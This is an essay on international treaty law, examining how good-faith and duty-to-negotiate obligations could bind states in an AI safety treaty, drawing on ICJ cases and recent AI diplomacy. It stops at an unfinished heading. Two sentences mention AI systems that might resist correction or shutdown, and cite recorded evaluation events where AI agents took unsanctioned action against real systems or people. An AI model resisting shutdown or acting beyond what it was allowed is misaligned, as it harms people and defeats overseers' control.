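# Good-Faith Obligations in an AI Safety Treaty: What Could Legally Bind States

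## How treaties bind states, and what AI agreements exist

States that want to reduce a shared danger by treaty can promise an outcome, such as a ceiling on the number of missiles. They can also promise effort, such as negotiating in good faith, cooperating or doing their best. Treaties on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate contain many promises of effort. A treaty on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) probably would too, since governments can usually agree on effort sooner than on limits. Some of these promises have real legal force and others have very little, depending mostly on their wording and on whether any court may hear a complaint.

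### Treaties, declarations and custom

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether it is called a convention, a protocol or a pact. The general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which is itself a treaty. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith, which means honestly and in line with its purpose. Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform, so a state whose parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute is still answerable to the other parties.

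In a political declaration, governments state shared aims without meaning to take on legal duties. The best-known example for AI is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. A state that ignores the declaration may lose the others' trust, but does not break any law. Lawyers identify a treaty by signs that the governments meant to bind themselves, such as the word "shall" and clauses on ratification and withdrawal; solemn language is not enough.

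No world legislature can impose a treaty on an unwilling state. The textbook chapter *The Law of Treaties* describes treaties as the fullest expression of the theory that international obligation comes from consent. States commonly consent in two steps. A minister or head of government signs the treaty, and the state later ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature alone creates only a narrow duty of restraint. Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force for any state.

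A state that does not join a treaty owes nothing under it. This is a serious constraint for AI, because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. A treaty without those two countries could bind a hundred others and still not cover most of the relevant laboratories. Treaties also normally bind states rather than companies, so a treaty about company conduct has to commit each state to regulating its own companies.

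Custom is the other main source of international law. A customary rule arises when states follow a practice generally and consistently because they regard it as law. Ambassadors, for example, were immune from arrest under custom long before any general treaty covered the subject. Custom binds even states that never signed a treaty, unless they objected persistently while the rule was forming. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as custom. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is too recent for states to have developed a customary rule specific to it. Older customary duties, such as the duty to take care that activities at home do not cause serious damage abroad, may still apply.

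A state breaches an obligation when its conduct falls short of what the obligation requires. It must then stop the breach and repair the harm it caused. If the breach of a treaty is serious enough, the other parties may also be entitled to suspend or end the treaty.

### Courts need consent as well

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, decides legal disputes between states. According to *How the Court Works* (2023), it can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, that is, its power to decide. A state can therefore break a binding treaty without any court having the power to rule on the breach.

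The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), by Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana, explains how states can consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Two states can agree to send a particular dispute to the Court. They can join a treaty with a jurisdiction clause, which gives the Court power over disputes under that treaty. A state can make a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. It can also consent after another state has filed a case against it. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, note that treaty-based jurisdiction plays a greater role in practice. The jurisdiction clause of an AI treaty therefore deserves as much attention from drafters as the duties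 themselves.

Arbitration also depends on consent. The states in dispute agree on a tribunal and help choose its members and procedure. The seven governments describe arbitration as flexible and quick but costly, whereas the United Nations pays the ICJ's administrative costs.

An ICJ judgment binds the states in the case, and they cannot appeal. If one of them fails to comply, the other can turn to the UN Security Council. Before ruling on the merits, the Court can also order provisional measures to prevent irreparable damage to the rights in dispute. An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body, and states cannot request one. *The Court at a Glance* (2023) counts five UN organs and 16 agencies that can, and describes the opinions as consultative and not binding unless an instrument has provided otherwise in advance. Lawyers and governments still treat them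 as authoritative statements of the law. If a treaty had no jurisdiction clause, the UN General Assembly could ask the Court what the treaty requires even if no party could sue another.

### Effort and outcome

International lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A doctor has an obligation of conduct to examine and treat a patient with proper skill. A doctor who does so has met the obligation even if the patient dies. A courier who guarantees delivery by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaches it if the parcel arrives on Monday, however hard the courier tried to deliver it on time.

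To prove a breach of an obligation of result, a complaining state has to show that the promised result did not happen. If the obligation is one of conduct, it has to show what the other state did and persuade a tribunal that a state taking its duty seriously would have done more. The accused government will hold much of this evidence. A state can still breach an obligation of conduct, just as a doctor who never opens a patient's file breaches a duty whatever happens to the patient.

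Three questions bring these points together for any clause in a treaty:

- Does it bind? The text must create a legal duty, and the state must have consented to it.
- Could a tribunal identify a breach? The duty must be definite enough for judges to compare it with what the state did or failed to do.
- What would follow from a breach? This depends on who may complain, whether a court has jurisdiction, and what the other parties may do if none has.

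A clause may be binding but so loose that almost any behaviour satisfies it, or it may be precise but have no court to rule on breaches.

### The Council of Europe's convention

These questions already apply to one AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

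The Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) is meant to make activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under most of its duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy and risk management. States must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state can either apply the Convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

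The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. It will enter into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the European Union. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join only after the convention enters into force, by an invitation that every existing party would have to agree to.

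If the Convention enters into force, a tribunal could identify breaches of some articles much more easily than others. Each party must report within two years on what it has done, and must set up or designate a body to oversee compliance. A tribunal could find a state that did neither in breach without settling a standard of care. Other articles ask only that states "seek to ensure" something, or encourage them to act. The closest provision to a prohibition requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, and it covers only uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

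In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights obligations as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means", where "means" is another word for conduct. The report also explains that the Convention creates no new human rights obligations, so the required result is largely conformity with duties the state already had. It accepts existing laws, administrative guidance and, for the private sector, voluntary measures as possible ways to comply. A complaining state would therefore have a hard time showing that a government with a data protection law and some published guidance had done too little. The report is an aid to understanding the Convention, however, and has no authority to settle its meaning.

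Breaching the Convention would have modest consequences. Parties in a dispute must try to settle it through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members. The Convention has no jurisdiction clause, so the ICJ could hear a dispute under it only if the states had consented in some other way. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

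The exemptions matter most for frontier AI. States need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect other international law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption largely covers the period before release, when developers train a frontier model and discover much of what it can do. The parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that come to light in research.

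Critics noticed the Convention's looseness early. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that protection had weakened during the drafting. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who considered the principles so broad and full of caveats that their enforceability was in doubt. Both criticisms seem fair, although the Convention is a human rights treaty and its drafters did not set out to control the development of the most powerful models.

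### Frontier AI and the appeal of promising effort

No treaty in force in late 2026 limits how capable an AI system states may build or let companies build. The US-China dialogue on AI has produced no such limit, and researchers' and campaigners' draft treaties remain proposals. Domestic law does not fill the gap either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers provisions on general-purpose AI in the European Union and 19 other places that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of those provisions were in binding law, and outside the European Union none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

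A safety treaty would aim to reduce the chance that such models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out damaging cyberattacks, or resist human attempts to correct or shut them down. These dangers cross borders. Some warning signs have already appeared in testing. Schwab and colleagues cite 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The UK AI Security Institute recorded these events across ten evaluation runs.

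Governments that accept all this may still refuse a limit. A state that stops at an agreed ceiling falls behind if its rival secretly continues, and President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". A promise to negotiate, or to make best efforts, requires less at the start and lets each side see how the other behaves before it gives anything up. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University made a similar case for modest first steps in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Sacks thought a formal agreement between the United States and China might be "near impossible", but that their leaders could make cooperation politically easier by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both.

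A treaty that the United States ratified would legally bind it like any other party. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. That argument is wrong about the law, but it may well be right as a forecast that the United States will not agree to strict limits. It is less clearly right about promises of effort, which require less. However, such a promise can be easy to sign precisely because it is so vague that no tribunal could ever find a breach.

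## What good faith means in treaty law

Diplomats readily add "in good faith" to promises of effort because no government wants to object to the phrase. In treaty law it refers to a standard of conduct, rather than a state of mind as in everyday speech. The standard is easiest to define by how the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies it. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 31 requires anyone who interprets a treaty to do so in good faith. Article 18 applies the same idea, without using the phrase, to the period between signature and entry into force.

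### Performing and interpreting a treaty

Article 26 adds a requirement of good faith to the rule that treaties bind. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text by a UN body of legal experts from which governments negotiated the Convention, explains why. Its commentary relies partly on cases in which a state had some discretion. Customs officials in Morocco had the power to value imported goods, and the ICJ held in 1952 that they had to use it reasonably and in good faith. In 1910 an arbitral tribunal held that Britain could keep regulating fishing in Canadian waters where Americans had fishing rights by treaty, but only in good faith and without violating the treaty.

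An AI treaty would probably leave governments a lot of discretion. Suppose it lets each state decide which models are risky enough to need testing before release. A government could make cautious, lenient or even some poor decisions without breaching that clause, but good faith would bar it from labeling every model from its own companies as low-risk without looking at any of them.

Under Article 31, an interpreter gives the words of a treaty their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If a text has two possible readings and only one lets the treaty work properly, the International Law Commission considered that good faith requires that reading. Suppose a treaty requires governments to report any "training run" that uses more than a certain amount of compute, the calculation needed to train a model. A developer trains a model in two stages, each just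 under the threshold, and its government reports neither. If "training run" could mean either one continuous job or the whole process of producing a model, a tribunal should choose the whole process, because otherwise any developer could keep its training from being reported by pausing halfway.

This way of reading a treaty cannot revise its text. In 1950 the ICJ advised on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, which had refused to appoint their members of the treaties' dispute commissions. The Court would not let the commissions go ahead without those members, because that would have meant revising the text. So if an AI treaty expressly defined a training run as one uninterrupted job, interpretation could not bring the two-stage run under the reporting duty. The other parties would have to argue that the government was performing the treaty in bad faith, which is harder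 to win.

### Trust and confidence, and where they stop

The best-known statement on good faith by the International Court of Justice (1974) comes from *Nuclear Tests*, a case about a promise that was not in a treaty. Australia had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not appear in court, but its president and ministers said publicly during 1974 that the tests that year would be its last in the atmosphere. Australia's Attorney-General thought these statements fell far short of an undertaking. The Court disagreed and held that a state's public statement can bind it if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return.

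The Court based this on good faith, which it called one of the basic principles governing how states create and perform legal obligations. It added that "trust and confidence are inherent in international co-operation" and that other states could therefore rely on France's promise and insist that France keep it. Since Australia now had what it had asked for, the Court saw nothing left to decide.

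Good faith does not create obligations by itself. The French statements had legal force because the Court found that France meant them to, and it added that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. A president who declared at a summit that the country would train no model above a stated size might bind the country in the same way, but saying only that it hoped not to would not bind it.

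Fourteen years later the Court stated the limit expressly. Nicaragua had sued Honduras over armed groups operating across their border. Honduras objected that "elementary considerations of good faith" prevented Nicaragua from going to court until the Contadora process, in which a group of Latin American governments was trying to mediate the region's conflicts, had finished. In *Border and Transborder Armed Actions*, the International Court of Justice (1988) replied that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". The objection would have failed anyway, because the Court found that the original mediation had ended before Nicaragua filed its case. But Tael (2016), in *Obligation to Negotiate in Good Faith and the Consequences of a Breach*, notes that the Court applied the limit again in a 1998 judgment between Cameroon and Nigeria, writing that good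 faith relates only to the fulfilment of existing obligations.

If an AI treaty records that the parties "intend to explore in good faith" the exchange of safety test results, it creates no duty to exchange anything, and probably none to explore, so the reference to good faith has no duty to apply to. If the treaty instead provides that each party "shall exchange" its results, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires good faith, and the extra words are unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to negotiation. Mik (2020) argues in *Pactum de Negotiando and Pactum de Contrahendo as International Obligations* that states have no general duty to negotiate and that such a duty cannot be presumed, but that a state that accepts one must perform it in good faith.

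Mik discusses an investment case in which a short qualification was enough to remove the duty to negotiate. The treaty said that an investor and the host state "shall, if possible," settle their disputes amicably. In 2011 the tribunal in *Roussalis v. Romania* held that this did not oblige Romania to negotiate. It added that Romania may have believed, reasonably and in good faith, that no amicable settlement was possible.

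### Abuse of rights, estoppel and legitimate expectations

Abuse of rights is one of several legal ideas about unfair conduct between states that governments sometimes argue together with good faith. A state abuses a right when it uses a power it has for a purpose that power was not meant to serve, or in a way that harms others for no good reason. If a treaty let a government postpone an inspection of a data centre for security reasons, and the government postponed every inspection, the other parties could call this an abuse. The idea is best understood as good faith applied to rights. Good faith is wider, because it also governs how a state carries out its duties and how it interprets the treaty.

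Estoppel stops a state from going back on a clear representation after another state has relied on it, if the relying state lost by doing so or the first state gained. Unlike the rule in *Nuclear Tests*, estoppel does not require that the first state intended to bind itself. A doctrine of legitimate expectations would go further and protect a state that had reasonably counted on another's conduct, even if it could not prove that it lost by doing so.

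The International Court of Justice considered both doctrines in its 2018 judgment in *Obligation to Negotiate Access*. Landlocked Bolivia asked the Court to find that Chile had a duty to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the Pacific, relying partly on more than a century of Chilean statements. The Court accepted that Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate. It rejected estoppel because being willing to negotiate is different from being obliged to, and because Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage.

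The Court rejected Bolivia's argument from legitimate expectations in a single paragraph. Bolivia had relied on arbitral awards in disputes between foreign investors and host states. The Court pointed out that those awards apply treaty clauses promising investors fair and equitable treatment, and held that they do not establish a principle of legitimate expectations in general international law.

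This matters for governments that make or hear repeated declarations about AI safety. If a state delayed its own AI programme because a rival kept announcing that it was ready to discuss limits, the state could prove a real loss, which Bolivia could not. Its claim would probably still fail if the rival had only ever expressed willingness, and a claim based on disappointed expectations alone would fail too.

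### Is the principle redundant?

Some lawyers have doubted that good faith has any legal effect. Tael cites the legal theorist Hans Kelsen and Harvard Law School's 1935 draft convention on treaties, which both treat it as only a moral standard. This view is more plausible than it may look. If a treaty requires a state to report its large training runs, a state that does not report them is in breach whatever its motives, and one that reports them grudgingly has complied. A judge can decide both cases without considering anyone's honesty. The 1988 judgment also seems to help the sceptics, because if good faith never creates a duty, it is unclear what it adds to existing ones.

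A state can follow the words of a duty and still defeat its purpose. In the 1930s Albania, which had promised equal treatment to its minorities, closed all private schools. It argued that this was equal treatment because the measure applied to everyone, but the Greek minority depended on those schools in a way the majority did not. The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, rejected the argument in 1935. The International Law Commission cites this case, among others, to show that discrimination must be absent in fact as well as in law, and that a state must not evade a duty by applying its text merely literally.

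Good faith will seldom change the result when a treaty duty is precisely worded, because a sensible interpretation is usually enough. The Permanent Court's ruling on the promise of equality can arguably be explained that way. Good faith matters more where a treaty leaves the decision to the state, as with the customs officials in Morocco. A tribunal then has no fixed outcome to compare with the state's conduct, and needs some standard for telling a real exercise of judgment from a pretence. Promises of effort leave many such decisions to governments, so good faith is likely to matter more for these promises than for numerical limits.

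### Signing a compute limit, then racing past it

A numerical limit raises a different problem before it takes effect. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a stated amount of compute and needs thirty ratifications to enter into force. A state signs it, and before the thirtieth ratification, a laboratory in that state rushes through a run at ten times the limit.

Signing the treaty does not yet bind the state to the limit, but it does create a narrow duty under Article 18 to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission regarded such a duty on signatories as generally accepted. It also proposed one for states still negotiating, but governments left that out of the final article. For treaties already in force, the Commission thought the duty to perform in good faith plainly included a duty not to frustrate their purpose. The International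 Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) also treats the duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose as customary, in connection with a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

A state complaining about the training run would first have to connect it to the other government. If a government laboratory did the run, this is simple. If a private company did, the complaining state would need evidence that the government ordered the run or took a real part in it, for example by supplying the chips. A government that only failed to stop the company has a good defence, since the treaty did not yet oblige it to stop anyone.

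It would be harder to show that the run defeated the treaty's purpose. The Commission's draft covered acts "tending to frustrate" the object of a treaty, whereas the final article covers only acts that "would defeat" it, which sounds like a higher bar. Exceeding the limit cannot be enough by itself, or signing would have the same effect as ratifying. The test is whether the treaty could still achieve its aim after the run. If the aim is to keep future runs under the limit while researchers improve safety methods, a tribunal would probably find no breach, because the state could still ratify and stay under the limit from then on.

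The complaint is much stronger if the treaty aims to prevent anyone from having a model above a certain capability. One completed training run might permanently defeat that aim, because others can copy the finished model and rivals may see no reason left to hold back. Drafters could strengthen the complaint by stating the aim clearly in the preamble, since the ICJ has used preambles to establish a treaty's purpose. They could also ban the use or storage of models above the limit. Treaties do not normally apply to acts completed before they enter into force, but they apply to situations that continue afterwards. Under such a ban, a state that rushed to finish its run before joining the treaty would have a model it could not lawfully keep.

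Proof that the government brought the run forward to beat the treaty would help the complaint. But on the wording of Article 18, a bad motive is neither required nor enough, because the test is what the act would do to the treaty. The Permanent Court accepted in 1926 that a signatory's misuse of its rights before ratification could breach the treaty if the state later ratified, but it also held that the complaining state must prove the misuse.

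Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force can last for years. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. For a state that has ratified, the duty ends if entry into force is unduly delayed. For a state that has only signed, Article 18 sets no time limit, and the duty continues until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Most signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention have signed but not ratified, although the convention's terms are so loose that it is hard to think of an act that would defeat its object and purpose.

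A state can easily end its duty under Article 18, which requires no particular form of announcement or notice period. In May 2002 the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party to the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which it had signed in 2000. A government that wanted to exceed a compute limit could send a similar letter and start training the next day. Article 18 would no longer prohibit the training, though the government would face political consequences and the letter would not excuse a run it had already carried out.

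## When a promise to negotiate is legally binding

States have no general duty to negotiate, so a government that walks out of talks breaks the law only if it had accepted such a duty, usually in an agreement. The leading judgment on when a state has accepted one is the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), in Bolivia's case against Chile.

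### A century of talks about the sea

Bolivia had more than 400 kilometres of Pacific coast when it became independent in 1825. Chile occupied that coast in the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, and a peace treaty of 1904 recognised it as Chilean "absolutely and in perpetuity". Under the same treaty Chile paid for a railway from the port of Arica towards La Paz and gave Bolivia free commercial transit through its territory and ports. Bolivia still wanted a port of its own, and Chile often agreed to discuss it. Bolivia later relied on these exchanges:

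| Year | Exchange | Why the Court found no duty to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Minutes of meetings at which Chile's envoy said Chile was willing to seek access to the sea for Bolivia | The minutes listed no commitments and included a statement that they created no rights or obligations |
| 1926 | Memorandum in which Chile's foreign minister said Chile had not rejected the idea of granting Bolivia a strip of territory and a port | Chile addressed it to the US Secretary of State, not to Bolivia, and accepted no obligation in it |
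| 1950 | Notes in which Bolivia proposed direct negotiations and Chile replied that it was open to them | The two notes did not match, and Chile expressed only willingness |
| 1961 | Memorandum from Chile's ambassador, repeating parts of the 1950 note | Repeating the earlier words created no obligation |
| 1975 | Charaña Declaration, in which both presidents resolved to continue a dialogue on issues such as Bolivia's landlocked situation | The language was political and did not specifically mention sovereign access to the sea |
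| 1986 | Separate communiqués in which the two foreign ministers announced a meeting | The wording differed, and neither minister mentioned sovereign access |
| 2000 | Algarve Declaration on a future agenda covering all essential issues | The foreign ministers showed only a willingness to start a dialogue |
| 2006 | Agenda of 13 points, including "the maritime issue" | Listing a topic did not oblige anyone to negotiate on it |

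Some of these talks were serious. In December 1975 Chile offered Bolivia a strip of land north of Arica, including its coast, in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian territory. A 1929 treaty gave Peru a veto over any such transfer. Peru proposed that all three countries share sovereignty over part of the area, but neither Chile nor Bolivia would accept this. Bolivia suspended diplomatic relations with Chile in 1978, and later rounds of talks also failed.

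Bolivia sued in 2013, relying on the jurisdiction clause of the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states. It did not ask the Court to award it any coast. Besides the exchanges in the table, Bolivia relied on Chile's public statements, Chile's silence when Bolivia asserted its position, estoppel and legitimate expectations. It also cited the charters of the United Nations and the Organization of American States (OAS), and 11 OAS resolutions. It argued that all of this together created a duty even if no single part did.

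### The test for a duty to negotiate

The International Court of Justice held that a state must establish a duty to negotiate in the same way as any other legal duty. If the state relies on an agreement, "the terms used by the parties, the subject-matter and the conditions ..." must show that both sides intended to be legally bound. Without express words of commitment, a court may still infer that intention by examining all the evidence objectively.

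The form of the agreement matters less. The Court accepted that joint communiqués and unwritten or tacit agreements can be binding, though the evidence for a tacit agreement must be "compelling".

The Court applied the test strictly to the 1950 notes. Bolivia's ambassador proposed that the two governments "formally enter into direct negotiations" on sovereign access. Chile replied that it was "open" to doing so, according to its own translation from the Spanish, or "willing" to, according to Bolivia's. The Court said the difference did not matter, because under either translation Chile expressed willingness but did not accept an obligation. It also pointed out that when states make an agreement by exchanging notes, the second state usually repeats the text of the first state's note and accepts it. Chile used different wording and asked for compensation.

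Bolivia's other arguments also failed. The UN and OAS charters require states to settle disputes peacefully but let them choose the method, so neither charter requires negotiation in particular. The OAS resolutions only recommended talks, and Chile did not make them binding by joining the consensus on a few of them. Silence can amount to consent, but only when another state's conduct calls for a response. When Bolivia signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it mentioned negotiations over the sea but did not claim that Chile was obliged to hold them, so Chile did not need to respond.

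### Why willingness was not enough

A state that says it is willing to negotiate is describing its present policy, which it can change, but undertaking to negotiate gives up some of that freedom. The Court added that negotiating on an issue at a given time does not by itself create a duty to negotiate on it. This seems right to me as both policy and law.

If each round of talks created a duty to hold another, cautious governments would have good reason to refuse the first meeting, and those that distrust each other over AI would be among the first to refuse.

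The Court briefly rejected the cumulative argument, holding that since none of Bolivia's legal bases created an obligation individually, considering them together could not change the result. It found by twelve votes to three that Chile had not undertaken to negotiate. Judges Robinson and Salam dissented, as did Yves Daudet, whom Bolivia had chosen as its judge for the case.

The dissenters have a reasonable case. The Court's test allows it to infer intention from all the evidence, so several statements that are inconclusive separately might be convincing together, even though repeating a statement that creates no obligation does not create one. The best evidence is probably the foreign ministers' joint declaration of 1977, in which they committed themselves "to do their part" to bring the negotiation to a happy end as soon as possible. The majority mentions that the ministers reaffirmed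 the need to continue negotiating, but does not discuss the word "committing". A ruling for Bolivia would also have required less of Chile than it might seem, because the duty Bolivia alleged did not include a commitment to reach agreement.

But the whole record contains a lot of evidence against Bolivia. Chile's president said in a 1923 interview that "legally, we have no commitment towards Bolivia", and in 1963 Chile rejected Bolivia's claim that the 1950 notes were a commitment. A court that weighed all the evidence together could easily have reached the same result.

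### Minutes that did bind: Qatar v. Bahrain

In 1994 the Court held that the minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement, though they looked much less formal than a presidential declaration. Qatar and Bahrain disputed some islands, shoals and their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. The foreign ministers of all three countries signed the minutes in Doha in December 1990. The minutes reaffirmed what Qatar and Bahrain had agreed earlier, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and allowed the two states to take the matter to the ICJ after that.

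Qatar filed a case against Bahrain at the International Court of Justice in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of talks, and its foreign minister said he had never meant to sign a legally binding agreement. The Court saw no need to decide what either minister had intended, because they had signed a text recording commitments that their governments had accepted. The Court later recalled in Bolivia's case that the minutes listed commitments and did not "merely give an account of discussions".

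Bolivia's 1920 minutes did not meet that test. They listed no commitments, and Bolivia's own foreign minister said in them that the declarations created no rights or obligations. Bolivia argued that he meant only the details of its access to the sea, not the promise to negotiate. The Court disagreed. It held that, because of his statement, even a clear Chilean promise in the minutes would not have been part of an agreement.

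A government that does not want to bind itself should say so in the text. Bahrain's minister explained his intention only after signing, which was too late.

### Markers of an intention to bind

No single feature settles every case, but drafters and judges can look for the following:

- The verbs are the best place to start. "Shall" and "undertakes" suggest a duty, while "is willing", "intends" and "hopes" suggest a policy. "Agrees to" is usually on the binding side, but a press release may use "agreed" simply to report how a meeting went. British officials who want a text not to bind write "will" instead of "shall" and "participants" instead of "parties".
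- A duty to negotiate needs a definite subject. "Limits on training runs above a stated amount of compute" is definite, whereas "AI issues" is as loose as the 2006 agenda's "maritime issue".
- Dates, steps and a procedure for deadlock make a legal commitment more plausible. The Doha minutes had a deadline and said what could happen after it.
- A single signed text, or notes with matching wording, is better evidence than separate announcements.
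- Final clauses deal with entry into force, duration, withdrawal and disputes. Governments have little reason to write a withdrawal clause for a text that binds nobody.
- Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. Registration is only moderate evidence, since one side can do it alone. Qatar registered the Doha minutes and Bahrain protested, but the Court held that late or missing registration does not make an agreement invalid.
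- A disclaimer is the strongest marker against a duty, particularly if the other side does not contest it.

A government's own classification of a document as a treaty carries little weight. Bolivia had entered the 1950 notes in its foreign ministry's treaty register, and Chile had printed the Charaña Declaration in its treaty series, but neither fact changed the outcome.

### The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

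President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced this as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments published texts.

The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its passage on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Super Intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange "will occur by November 2026". The two countries also "agreed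 to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

China's text appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the state news agency. It is almost the same, with three differences:

- The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue, where the American text treats it as already established.
- The next exchange will occur "in" November, not "by" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.
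- The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, probably because officials had already discussed AI before the summit, as China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

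The dialogue almost certainly creates no duty to negotiate. Its purpose is to "exchange views", which does not require either side to make or consider a proposal, and its subject covers every risk and benefit of AI. Even if the promise were binding, the only definite step it includes is one more meeting.

The incident channel is a closer case. A lawyer arguing that the promise to create it is binding would point out that "agree to establish" is stronger than anything Chile wrote to Bolivia in 1950, and that the channel is a specific thing that either exists or does not. The lawyer would also note that neither passage contains a disclaimer and that, unlike the communiqués of 1986, the two passages are so similar that officials probably settled the wording together.

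But most of the other markers are missing. The governments published separate summaries rather than a single signed text, and the passages on AI have no final clauses. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

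The other items on the list also suggest that it was political. Xinhua put the AI channel alongside the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta and a reminder that the countries were allies in the Second World War. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. The officials evidently knew how to call for a further document, but they did not call for one on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It was published a few hours before the White House fact sheet, but the fact sheet does not make it wrong.

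A tribunal would therefore probably find that neither country had bound itself to set up the channel. If it found otherwise, a state that refused to create the channel would breach the promise, but one that created it and then failed to report an incident would not, because neither text requires any particular notification. The question is unlikely to reach the ICJ, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, China has no such acceptance in force, and the September texts contain no jurisdiction clause.

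The plans for November were more detailed but no more binding. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes more of the speech behind that report, in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. His words express an expectation, not an undertaking, and any text from the Shenzhen meeting would have to pass the same test as the September texts to be binding.

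The United States has accepted a binding duty of this kind before. In a 1971 agreement, it and the Soviet Union undertook to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement was a single signed text with clauses on its duration and entry into force. An AI incident channel could follow the same model if the two governments first agreed on which incidents they had to report.

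## What a state must do once it has promised to negotiate

A treaty that clearly obliged two governments to negotiate limits on frontier AI would impose an obligation of conduct. No general treaty defines what conduct such an obligation requires. Judges and arbitrators have worked that out case by case since the 1920s, mostly in disputes about territory, water and money.

### Talks without a duty to agree

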